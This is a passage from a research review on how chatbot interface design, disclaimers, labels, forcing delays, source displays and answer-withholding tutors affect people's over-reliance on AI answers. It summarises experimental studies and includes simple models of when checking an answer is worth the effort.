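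A warning could still be useful if it led people to check answers, even if it didn't change how they rated them. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues asked 1,417 people in Germany whether they would verify AI answers about the 2024 European elections. The study was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an example to see which ones affect people's choices. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People mostly wanted to verify answers they already doubted. They are therefore least likely to act on a disclaimer when an answer is wrong but sounds plausible, which is when they most need it.

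### Telling users that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The company that provides the chatbot is responsible for this, even if it is based outside the EU, when people in the EU use the chatbot's output. Article 50 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, makes an exception where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines.

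Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under a separate duty, providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks.

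Some US states have narrower rules. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use mainly for company. Their operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Another California law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

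These laws are meant to prevent people from mistaking a machine for a person. They can't do much about over-reliance on ChatGPT, because its users already know that it is AI and the notice is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

Labels can even raise trust. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested labels on 60 pupils at a Chinese high school, who looked at social media posts with replies from AI bots and at news posts with AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw simple ones such as "Image is AI-generated," and a third saw more detailed ones, which for images included a request to judge carefully.

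The simple label significantly raised pupils' trust in the bots and willingness to interact with them, but lowered their trust in the news posts. Compared with no label, the detailed label did not significantly change trust in the bots, but it made pupils less willing to share the news. The researchers suggest that pupils are relaxed about AI in conversation but more sceptical when credibility matters.

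The study had 54 usable questionnaires across three groups and measured many outcomes, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Pupils also only read the bots' replies, which were about feelings and social events, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that answers factual questions. Half of the news posts were fake, but the main results combine them with the real ones, so they don't show whether the labels helped pupils spot the fake posts.

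### Several cues at once

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, combined two light measures, source labels and a short panel. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about a service or travel decision and another about sleep and tiredness. Half the participants saw the answers with source labels and a panel with a warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, and advice to check authoritative sources and consult professionals where appropriate.

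| | Plain chat | With safety cues |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Comprehension (0–8) | 6.32 | 6.33 |
| Opened the optional source information | 27% | 42% |

The cues significantly raised participants' intention to verify and lowered perceived trustworthiness, with no detectable loss of comprehension. They did not significantly change participants' intention to rely or their opening of the source information.

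People can easily say they would check an answer, so their stated intentions are weak evidence of what they will do. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people stressed the importance of sources, but some admitted that clicking through to them can feel like too much effort. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how often users of several chatbots checked references. ChatGPT users checked them most, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time.

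Screenshots also remove much of what draws attention away from a warning in real use. Someone choosing a train for this afternoon wants an answer quickly and will have seen the same warning many times. In Yu and colleagues' study, people could only look at the chat and answer questions about it. The only action the researchers recorded was opening a short panel of source information below those questions, which they describe as a sign of curiosity rather than real checking. The chatbot's answers contained no errors, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance.

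Because the cues always appeared together, it is unclear from the study which of them worked. The source labels had generic names, such as "authoritative source A", and pointed to no actual source. In Knor and colleagues' experiment, highly credible sources made people less inclined to verify, so all the benefit may have come from the panel, while the labels did some harm. Two more groups, one with only the labels and one with only the panel, would have shown the effect of each. If the labels do reassure people, a developer who copied all the cues would be reassuring users with labels that have no evidence behind them.

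### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick, habitual decisions so that people think a problem through. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice because they suspected that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives. They thought people were more likely to form a general impression of the AI's competence and use that to decide whether to follow its advice.

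They gave 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each in terms of carbohydrates and flavour. It was right about the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with or without a confidence percentage. Others saw one of three forcing designs:

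- They made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
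| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI, and accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, the share of correct choices fell from about 72% to 67%. Discernment therefore rose from about 8 points to 19, but the AI was right so often that this small loss cancelled most of the gain from reduced over-reliance. On these figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about four times in five. That threshold is rough because it depends on small differences between rounded averages.

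Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI less and were less keen to use it often, but these differences were small and not statistically significant. The main evidence for a trade-off between reducing over-reliance and pleasing users is a correlation: people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. This may partly reflect differences between people, since someone who trusts AI in general would probably rate any design highly and follow the AI's mistakes.

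Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For people who enjoy it less, the figures were 7% and 3%, and the difference was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove, so the unequal benefit was mainly in choosing the replacement, which was the harder part of the task.

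The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but they may not work equally well in a chat. The 30-second wait gave people time to look at the meal and form their own view. In a chat, people may instead take a pause as a sign of thought, as some did in Tan and colleagues' experiment. A pause may help only if people have something to work on while they wait. Making people ask for the suggestion also adds little effort in a chat, since they have already asked by typing the question.

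### Three ways to change a chatbot's advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three measures designed for LLMs. They gave 400 people two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered each question, saw advice generated by GPT-4o, then answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad.

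One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw advice that ended with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw advice with pink and red highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. With the jars, for example, it showed the steps of the calculation but left out the final sum.

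The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, people count as following the advice if their answer moved more than halfway towards it.

| Task and measure | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| LSAT, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
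| LSAT, answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jars, ordinary advice | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Jars, highlighting | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Jars, answer left out | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

On the LSAT questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting each significantly reduced over-reliance. Both also seemed to increase under-reliance, though not significantly. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the overall score for appropriate reliance (p = 0.04), which the researchers defined as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. The disclaimer was also the only measure with which people's confidence rose less after following bad advice than after following good advice.

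The disclaimer's success is encouraging but uncertain. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of the overall score, testing each intervention once on the LSAT questions and at three cut-offs for the jars. Only this one was significant, with a p-value of 0.04, and one such result in 12 could easily occur by chance. None of the interventions significantly changed how accurate people's final answers were. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

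If the effect is real, it doesn't contradict the sunscreen experiment, because Bo and colleagues measured decisions rather than ratings, and their participants had already worked out an answer they could return to. Answering first is one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, so every group had some forcing, including the one given ordinary advice. The disclaimer may do less for someone who opens a chat with no answer in mind.

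Leaving out the answer had very different effects on the two tasks. With the jars, people relied less on the advice but got no better at telling good advice from bad, following both equally often. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it in full. Many may have decided that the missing sum wasn't worth working out. With the LSAT questions, people had to understand the argument to find the advised answer, and that understanding also let them judge the answer, so the extra effort was more useful.

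All three measures made the advice seem less helpful. Highlighting also made it seem less accurate, even though the share of bad advice was the same in every group (half).

### Putting the sources in view

Another approach is to make answers easier to check. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested four ways of showing a chatbot's sources with 372 people, who used the chatbot to write a short essay on a policy question. The sources appeared in a list that people had to open, as cards at the end of each reply, as a card that popped up when people hovered over a citation, or as cards in a sidebar, each level with its citation.

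The pop-up cards made it easy for people to check a source during the task without losing their place. As replies included more citations, people with the sidebar did better than the others on an automated score for critical thinking and combining evidence. A sidebar keeps the evidence in view, so readers don't have to decide to look at it, which may matter more when there are many citations.

However, everyone had to watch a video about using the sources and cite at least four of them, so the study can't show whether a sidebar would attract people who normally ignore sources. It scored essays, so it also can't show whether people noticed when a source didn't support the chatbot's claim.

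Prompting people to check sources isn't enough if they can't judge what they find. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, people who knew more about chatbots weren't more likely to verify answers, but they were more often correct when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that this knowledge affects how people assess information, not how often they look for it. A prompt to check sources wouldn't give people that knowledge.

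Some people accept an answer even when they know they can't check it. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), which compared web search with chat, one participant laughed about being unable to verify the chatbot's answer, then said they would trust it completely.

### Assistants that hold back the answer

The most restrictive measure is to withhold the answer. Many tutoring chatbots use the Socratic method, replying with questions or hints so that students work out the solution themselves. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a randomised study in which students with an ordinary chatbot did better while practising but worse on a later test taken without it. Students whose chatbot withheld answers kept the gain in practice and did not do worse on the test.

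This is good evidence that holding back answers can protect learning, but learning and over-reliance are different outcomes. A student who copies a correct solution has relied on the chatbot appropriately by this report's definition, but has learned little. Holding back answers also prevents students from accepting wrong ones, though they could still follow a wrong hint.

Students often press for the answer. In *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026), asking what to do next was the second most common kind of message students sent, at 4.4%. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that students can get around a tutor's guidance by rephrasing their request or asking more directly. They also risk little socially by doing this, whereas a student who badgered a human teacher might feel embarrassed.

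The tutor in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) is designed to respond with guiding questions when students paste in a mathematical proof exercise, but to give the solution to anyone who keeps asking for it. Pisan's programming tutor is much stricter because frustrated students could sometimes get around a written instruction to the model. Ordinary software limits how much help each reply may contain, using an eight-step scale. A detector removes solution code, and a second LLM checks risky replies. After Pisan stopped the tutor from revealing whole solutions, it began naming the exact bug instead, and Pisan had to prevent that too.

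Students with a strict AI tutor can still use another chatbot. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 20 of 132 programming students (15%) said they had done so during the experiment. Students sent 11.1 messages per problem to a Socratic assistant that hadn't been given the problem, but 5.1 to one that had. The second figure is close to the 4.1 and 4.7 messages they sent to assistants that answered directly. Much of the extra messaging therefore came from the missing information and not from the Socratic method alone.

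*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) found that students under severe time pressure resisted guiding questions they couldn't skip, and argues that looking at the answer first can be a sensible way to decide how much effort a problem needs. In *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026), one frustrated student called the assistant "broken" because it wouldn't answer directly, but students who gave up on getting answers from it often worked out solutions with their partners.

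This measure is unlikely to spread far beyond education. Teachers can explain to a class why the chatbot holds back answers, but a company has no such justification when its customers want to know when a shop closes.

### Better judgment or less acceptance?

Standing disclaimers, fixed delays and missing conclusions are the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so they can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by leading them to consult other evidence. The same is true of the random hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment.

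This may explain why the same measure worked better on some tasks than on others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so people can find the flaw in bad advice by rereading the question. A photograph of a meal shows the rice that the AI overlooked. But people could not see many of the beans in the jars, and Bo and colleagues had asked them not to use outside help, so thinking longer gave them little new evidence. A chatbot user who asks about an unfamiliar medicine likewise gains little from thinking longer, unless they open a source or ask a pharmacist.

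Developers could also add effort only where the model is likely to be wrong. Bo and colleagues mention showing disclaimers only when error rates are high, partly so that people don't learn to ignore them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and 7 of those errors are among the 20 answers with the lowest confidence scores. A 30-second pause before every answer would add 50 minutes. Pausing before only those 20 would add 10 minutes and cover most of the errors. But users might then assume that any answer without a pause is correct, and accept the other three errors more readily.

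## Does a well-designed chat interface lead to over-reliance?

An interface that makes answers quick and pleasant to get can increase over-reliance, because it removes work during which people might have noticed errors. Making answers easy to check can reduce over-reliance. The net effect depends on how often the model is wrong, how much harm an error would do and how much effort a check takes.

### Two meanings of good design

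People may call a chat interface good because it is easy to use, meaning that they can get an answer and act on it with little time and effort. They may also mean that it helps them judge which answers are right. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks how long her landlord has to repair it. A chatbot that replies "14 days" is easy to use. A list of search results takes longer to read, but she will probably notice if two housing websites give different deadlines.

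A chat interface can be easy to use and still help people judge its answers. If a chatbot gives a user a legal deadline, a link that opens the law at the relevant sentence saves her effort and helps her check the deadline. A compulsory 30-second wait would make the chatbot harder to use without giving her anything to compare the deadline with.

### Product research with an LLM or a search engine

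In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people get a direct answer instead of a list of links. They randomly assigned 90 people in the US to use either a search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. In each of five tasks, participants chose a vehicle for a delivery business by working out which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length.

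The researchers chose the fifth task because the LLM tended to get it wrong. It often gave the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look smaller.

| | Search engine | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, four easy tasks | 92% | 95% |
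| Correct choices, hard task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1–5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The LLM tool halved the time people needed, and accuracy on the easy tasks did not differ significantly. On the hard task, the tool gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle, an over-reliance rate of 100%. The other 24 got accurate answers and chose correctly.

Higher trust doesn't seem to explain this, because the two groups rated the reliability of their results almost the same. The way people asked mattered more. Among those who asked only once, most of the people who got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate answers. With a search engine, people often have to break a comparison into smaller questions. The LLM tool let them skip that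 step, though taking it might have given them the right figures.

Unlike a full chatbot, the tool treated every query separately, because Spatharioti and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of direct answers from that of conversation. It also gave no links, and participants were told to use only their assigned tool, so its users could check an answer only by asking again. Current chatbots are more accurate and often cite sources, but people have also accepted wrong answers in experiments where they could search the web.

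The researchers chose to make one task in five hard, so that proportion doesn't show how often hard tasks occur in real life. If 5 tasks in 100 were like the hard one, and the two tools led to equal accuracy on the rest, people would make about two more wrong choices per 100 tasks with the LLM tool than with the search engine, and save about three hours. The time saved is worth the extra errors for someone choosing where to have lunch, but perhaps not for someone buying vans.

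As a remedy, the researchers coloured the measurements in the LLM's answers by the probability the model had given them, with red for 50% or less. They tested this in a second experiment with 120 people. On the hard task, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone, and 58% with red for low confidence and green for high.

The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw the colours and began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on an easy task and 15 of 31 did so on the hard one. Without the colours, only 2 of 19 such people asked one on either task. The colours therefore increased checking mainly where the answer was wrong, which is better than making people suspicious of every answer.

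Similar shading did not improve accuracy in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that Spatharioti and colleagues designed their experiment so that the colours were informative and checking worked. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the hard task, so that first answer tended to be wrong and shaded red, while a follow-up query tended to return the right figures. An ordinary chatbot may be confidently wrong, and may repeat the mistake when asked again. Even in the favourable conditions of Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, more than 40% of people who saw the colours chose the wrong vehicle.

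### A chatbot and a factory dashboard

People can find a chatbot more useful than another interface without having more confidence in it. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered questions about a simulated factory. They used a dashboard of charts and tables for two tasks and a GPT-4o chatbot with the same data for the other two. Some tasks only required looking up a figure, while others required a decision, such as choosing which machine would save the most energy if it switched off automatically when idle.

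| | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both or equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated more useful | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Inspired more confidence | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Would choose when speed matters | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Would choose when a direct answer is needed | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Would choose when confidence is needed | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The chatbot's measured advantages were less consistent than its usefulness ratings. People were significantly faster with it on two of the four tasks and more accurate on one. The other differences were unclear, which is unsurprising because about ten people used each interface per task.

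In interviews, participants said the dashboard gave them confidence because they could see the underlying values. One said of the chatbot that "you don't even need to think about it". Some asked it the same question again to see whether the answer changed. But participants often finished tasks using chatbot answers they doubted, so a preference for the dashboard "when confidence is needed" may not predict what people do when busy.

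Eighteen of the 20 participants had a background in computer science and probably knew more than most people about chatbots' failings. The study compared only one chatbot with one dashboard, and some participants got lost in the dashboard's menus. One of the researchers has a senior role at the company that supplied the dashboard, but most ratings favoured the chatbot. The study didn't report how often participants accepted wrong answers from the chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot's convenience led to over-reliance.

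In both studies, people preferred direct answers but did not consider them more dependable. Ease of use may therefore increase over-reliance without raising trust, because people see fewer things that would make them doubt an answer.

### Questions and objections in real conversations

Records of real use show that people question chatbots fairly often. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 exchanges. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked the chatbot to support its answer (checking) or disputed the answer (challenging) in 28.7% of these.

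How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help fell into this group, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. Someone who runs a suggested command soon sees whether it works, which may explain part of the difference.

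The chatbots often appealed to authority without giving users an easy way to check. About 31.9% of the qualifying answers mentioned research, experts, reports or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small audit, about a third of the answers that software had flagged as appealing to authority did not, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The records may also have lost links that users saw, which would make the 1.33% too low. They contain no source for about 40% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite one.

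Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer that expressed uncertainty. Relative to accepting the answer, checking was 1.10 times as likely, and challenging 1.04 times as likely, as when an answer expressed no uncertainty. The expressed uncertainty may not be the cause, since chatbots may express it more often on questions that users would have checked anyway. Some users may also have searched the web after an uncertain answer, as people did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but transcripts would not show this.

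The 28.7% figure doesn't measure how often users successfully verified an answer, because the analysis doesn't show whether they opened a link or whether the answer was right. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though they have only asked the same model again.

The analysis also leaves out every answer that got no reply. If the tenant reads the wrong deadline and closes the window, the data don't show whether she accepted it and wrote to her landlord or went to look up the law. Another LLM classified the replies. One person reviewed a sample of those it had labelled as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many such replies the LLM missed. The users had also chosen to share their conversations or allow researchers to collect them, so they may not be typical.

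### Five patterns linked to accepted errors

Liu and colleagues planted errors in their chatbot's replies so they could connect people's actions with their over-reliance. They put 11 errors in its material for an article summary and 20 in its advice for a trip to Copenhagen, then counted how many remained in each person's final work. In a third task, people ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, and the researchers measured how much worse people did with the misleading chatbot than without it.

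The researchers split the logs of people's actions into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences. They found five patterns among the groups with unusually high or low over-reliance.

| Pattern | People who relied more on wrong answers | People who relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
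| Starting the task | no early reading pattern found | read the task closely first |
| Consulting the chatbot | returned to it for each item in a ranking | read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Moving and editing | scrolled quickly to obvious places and pasted long passages | placed the cursor precisely and changed details |
| Hesitating | paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | not found |

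Hesitation is especially relevant to chat, because these people had noticed that something might be wrong and could easily ask a follow-up question. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until it convinced them. A follow-up question is a weak check if the model defends its mistake. Liu and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to defend its mistakes, whereas an ordinary chatbot might correct itself, or might abandon a right answer when challenged. Only nine people showed this pattern, all in the survival task.

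These patterns are only correlations, and the 15-minute limit on each task may have contributed to them. Liu and colleagues say they don't have enough data to build a system that predicts over-reliance. They suggest that interfaces respond to these patterns, for example by marking names and numbers for checking when someone repeatedly pastes text. This would interrupt fewer people than a warning on every answer, but they haven't tested it.

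### When is checking worth the effort?

Some over-reliance may be a reasonable choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right four times in five.

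When people saw only the AI's suggested exit from a maze, they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones, which were easier to solve alone. Highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where it saved people the most work, but made no detectable difference in small or medium ones. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace it themselves.

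Over-reliance disappeared when the error was obvious. In a version of the maze task where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The mazes are much simpler than most questions people ask a chatbot. People can check the exit using only the highlighted path, but a chatbot's explanation may repeat a false statement that they can't recognise as false. The studies are therefore good evidence that people use easy, conclusive checks, but not that explanations in general reduce over-reliance.

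Vasconcelos and colleagues don't reduce their account to a formula, but a simple rule captures the main idea. Checking an answer is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the time lost by acting on the wrong answer, and c is the time a check takes. Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds 80% of errors, an ordinary error wastes 30 minutes, and a serious one wastes 600.

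| Chance of error (p) | Loss (L) | Expected saving (p × d × L) | Worth a 3-minute check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30 minutes | 4.8 minutes | yes |
| 0.05 | 30 minutes | 1.2 minutes | no |
| 0.05 | 600 minutes | 24 minutes | yes |

Checking is worthwhile if the model makes ordinary errors more than one time in eight, or serious errors more than about one time in 160. The rule assumes that finding an error prevents the whole loss and that checking never leads someone to reject a right answer. If checking sometimes does, it is less useful, especially with an accurate model, because more of the answers are right and could be wrongly rejected.

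In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About 11% described adapting their trust to the situation, and one wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted only those who mentioned it in open answers. About half said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in LLMs, which could mean that they had ignored the problem or already allowed for it.

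### What each design changes

People decide whether to check an answer based on their estimates of p, d, L and c, which may be wrong. An interface can change the real values, people's estimates of them, or both.

| Design | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| One composed answer instead of search results | raises c, because comparing sources becomes a separate job |
| Link to the exact supporting passage | lowers c and may raise d |
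| Citations that people don't open | lower the estimate of p without changing p |
| Warm or conversational manner | may lower the estimate of p; training for warmth can raise p itself |
| Signs of doubt on likely errors | raise the estimate of p where p is high |
| Standing disclaimer | raises the estimate of p for every answer, if people read it |
| Explanation from the same model | may lower c, but gives a low d if it repeats the mistake |
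| Reminder of what an error would cost | raises the estimate of L |
| Forced thinking before the answer | reduces the effort people save by accepting at once |

Output that looks finished may also lower people's estimate of p, which would fit the small drop in questioning that Anthropic's AI Fluency Index found in conversations with artifacts.

Most design choices that make chat pleasant affect how much effort checking takes or how likely users think an error is, so they can reduce checking even when an error would do serious harm. A tenant sees the same kind of reply whether she asks for a friendlier greeting or a legal deadline, with no sign that the deadline should be checked. An interface could show sources beside legal deadlines, doses and payments, where errors are more harmful, and omit them for greetings.

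Reducing the time a check takes (c) is useful only if the check is likely to catch errors. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" takes a few seconds, but if the model usually defends its mistakes, the chance of catching an error (d) might be 0.1. If the answer has a 0.20 chance of being wrong (p) and an ordinary error wastes 30 minutes, the expected saving is only 0.6 minutes. If the reply also convinces the user that the answer is right, the question may do harm by preventing a better check.

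### Why better models make errors harder to catch

As models become more accurate, people have good reason to check less. Suppose someone asks 1,000 questions and loses 30 minutes to each error, with the other values the same as before.

| | Model wrong 20% of the time | Model wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
| Best general policy | check every answer | check none |
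| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 50 |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 100% |
| Time lost to checks and errors | 4,200 minutes | 1,500 minutes |

With the better model, the user accepts more wrong answers and the over-reliance rate is five times as high, but the user saves 45 hours.

The remaining errors are harder to correct, partly because people get less feedback. Someone who checks every answer from the weaker model finds an error about once in six checks, or every 19 minutes of checking. With the better model, finding an error takes 25 checks, or 75 minutes. People who stop checking because they think it wastes time may not notice if the model is much worse on a new subject.

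Errors can also cluster in one kind of question, which an average error rate doesn't show. The better model might make 9 of its 50 errors on 900 everyday questions and the other 41 on 100 questions about local law. Checking all 1,000 answers would take more time than it saved, but checking the 100 legal ones would take 300 minutes and save about 980. A cue that picks out those 100 answers could therefore be more useful than one that makes people slightly more careful with everything.

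The remaining errors may also be subtler. If better models mostly stop making obvious mistakes, d will be lower for those that remain. If d fell from 0.8 to 0.4, an ordinary check would be worthwhile only if the model were wrong more than a quarter of the time. As models improve, general measures such as forced delays also do more harm, because a larger share of the answers they lead people to reject are right.

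Using a chatbot may not make people better at spotting errors, either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) compared how people judged misinformation while talking with an AI and how they later judged new misinformation unaided. The conversations made people believe less misinformation but didn't give them lasting skill at recognising it. A chatbot can therefore make a user's beliefs more accurate without making the user better prepared for when it is wrong.

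### The case against ease and the case for it

Critics of easy interfaces can argue that the effort older tools required was useful. People who compared several pages saw dates and disagreements even if they hadn't set out to check anything. People can't respond sensibly to p if the interface hides such signs that it is high. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, removing that effort cut accuracy on the hard task from 93% to 47%, and users' ratings suggest they didn't know they were less accurate.

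Errors can also harm people who had no say in whether the answer was checked. If a lawyer cites a case that the model invented, the client and the court are harmed too, so the lawyer may check less than would be best for everyone. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. The survey can't show how many of those mistakes a less convenient tool would have prevented.

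Defenders of easy-to-use interfaces can reply that most answers are right and that people reject too many of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. People rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and accepted wrong advice in about 15.3%, so under-reliance led to more bad decisions than over-reliance. The study wasn't about chatbots, but it shows why designers shouldn't assume that people need to be more suspicious.

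An easy interface also saves people time, some of which they can spend on answers that matter. Without a chatbot, people don't always do careful research. A tenant who finds legal websites confusing might guess the deadline or never write to her landlord. A chat also lets her ask what a legal term means, which could help her check the law itself.

Direct answers probably do increase over-reliance when they hide evidence that people would otherwise have seen, as critics argue. But the clearest experiment used an old model that gave no sources, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect with current chatbots. Some over-reliance can also be acceptable, as defenders say, when errors are rare and do little harm. That argument is much weaker for medicine, law and large purchases, where even a small chance of error can justify checking the answer.

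### The commercial pull towards ease

Companies have a reason to favour ease of use, because users notice it immediately and may never notice the errors they accept. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, participants rated the LLM tool far above the search engine, although more than half of those using the LLM tool had just chosen the wrong vehicle. A company that compared the two by satisfaction alone would choose the LLM tool.

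Measures that make people think tend to do badly in such comparisons, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) and Zheng and colleagues note. First-person hedges made people less willing to use Kim and colleagues' system again. In Spatharioti and colleagues' second experiment, average ratings of the experience were 4.2 without colours, 3.9 with red alone and 3.7 with both colours. These differences weren't significant, but they might still lead a product team to drop the colours. A company could therefore remove helpful features one at a time without intending to encourage over-reliance.

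This is an inference from users' ratings, since none of these studies examined how companies make decisions. Companies also face pressures in the other direction. Eighteen of the 20 people in Figliè and colleagues' study would choose the dashboard when they needed confidence, which suggests that some customers would pay for answers they can inspect. A chatbot that becomes known for costly mistakes may lose business customers. And a company can keep a chatbot easy to use while supporting good judgement by adding features that make answers easier to check, such as a link to the exact passage.

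A company could also change what it measures by planting known errors in test conversations with volunteers and recording how many errors they accept, how many right answers they reject and how satisfied they are. These measures would show both effects of the colours in the SUV experiment, which lowered satisfaction by up to half a point and more than doubled the share of correct choices on the hard task.
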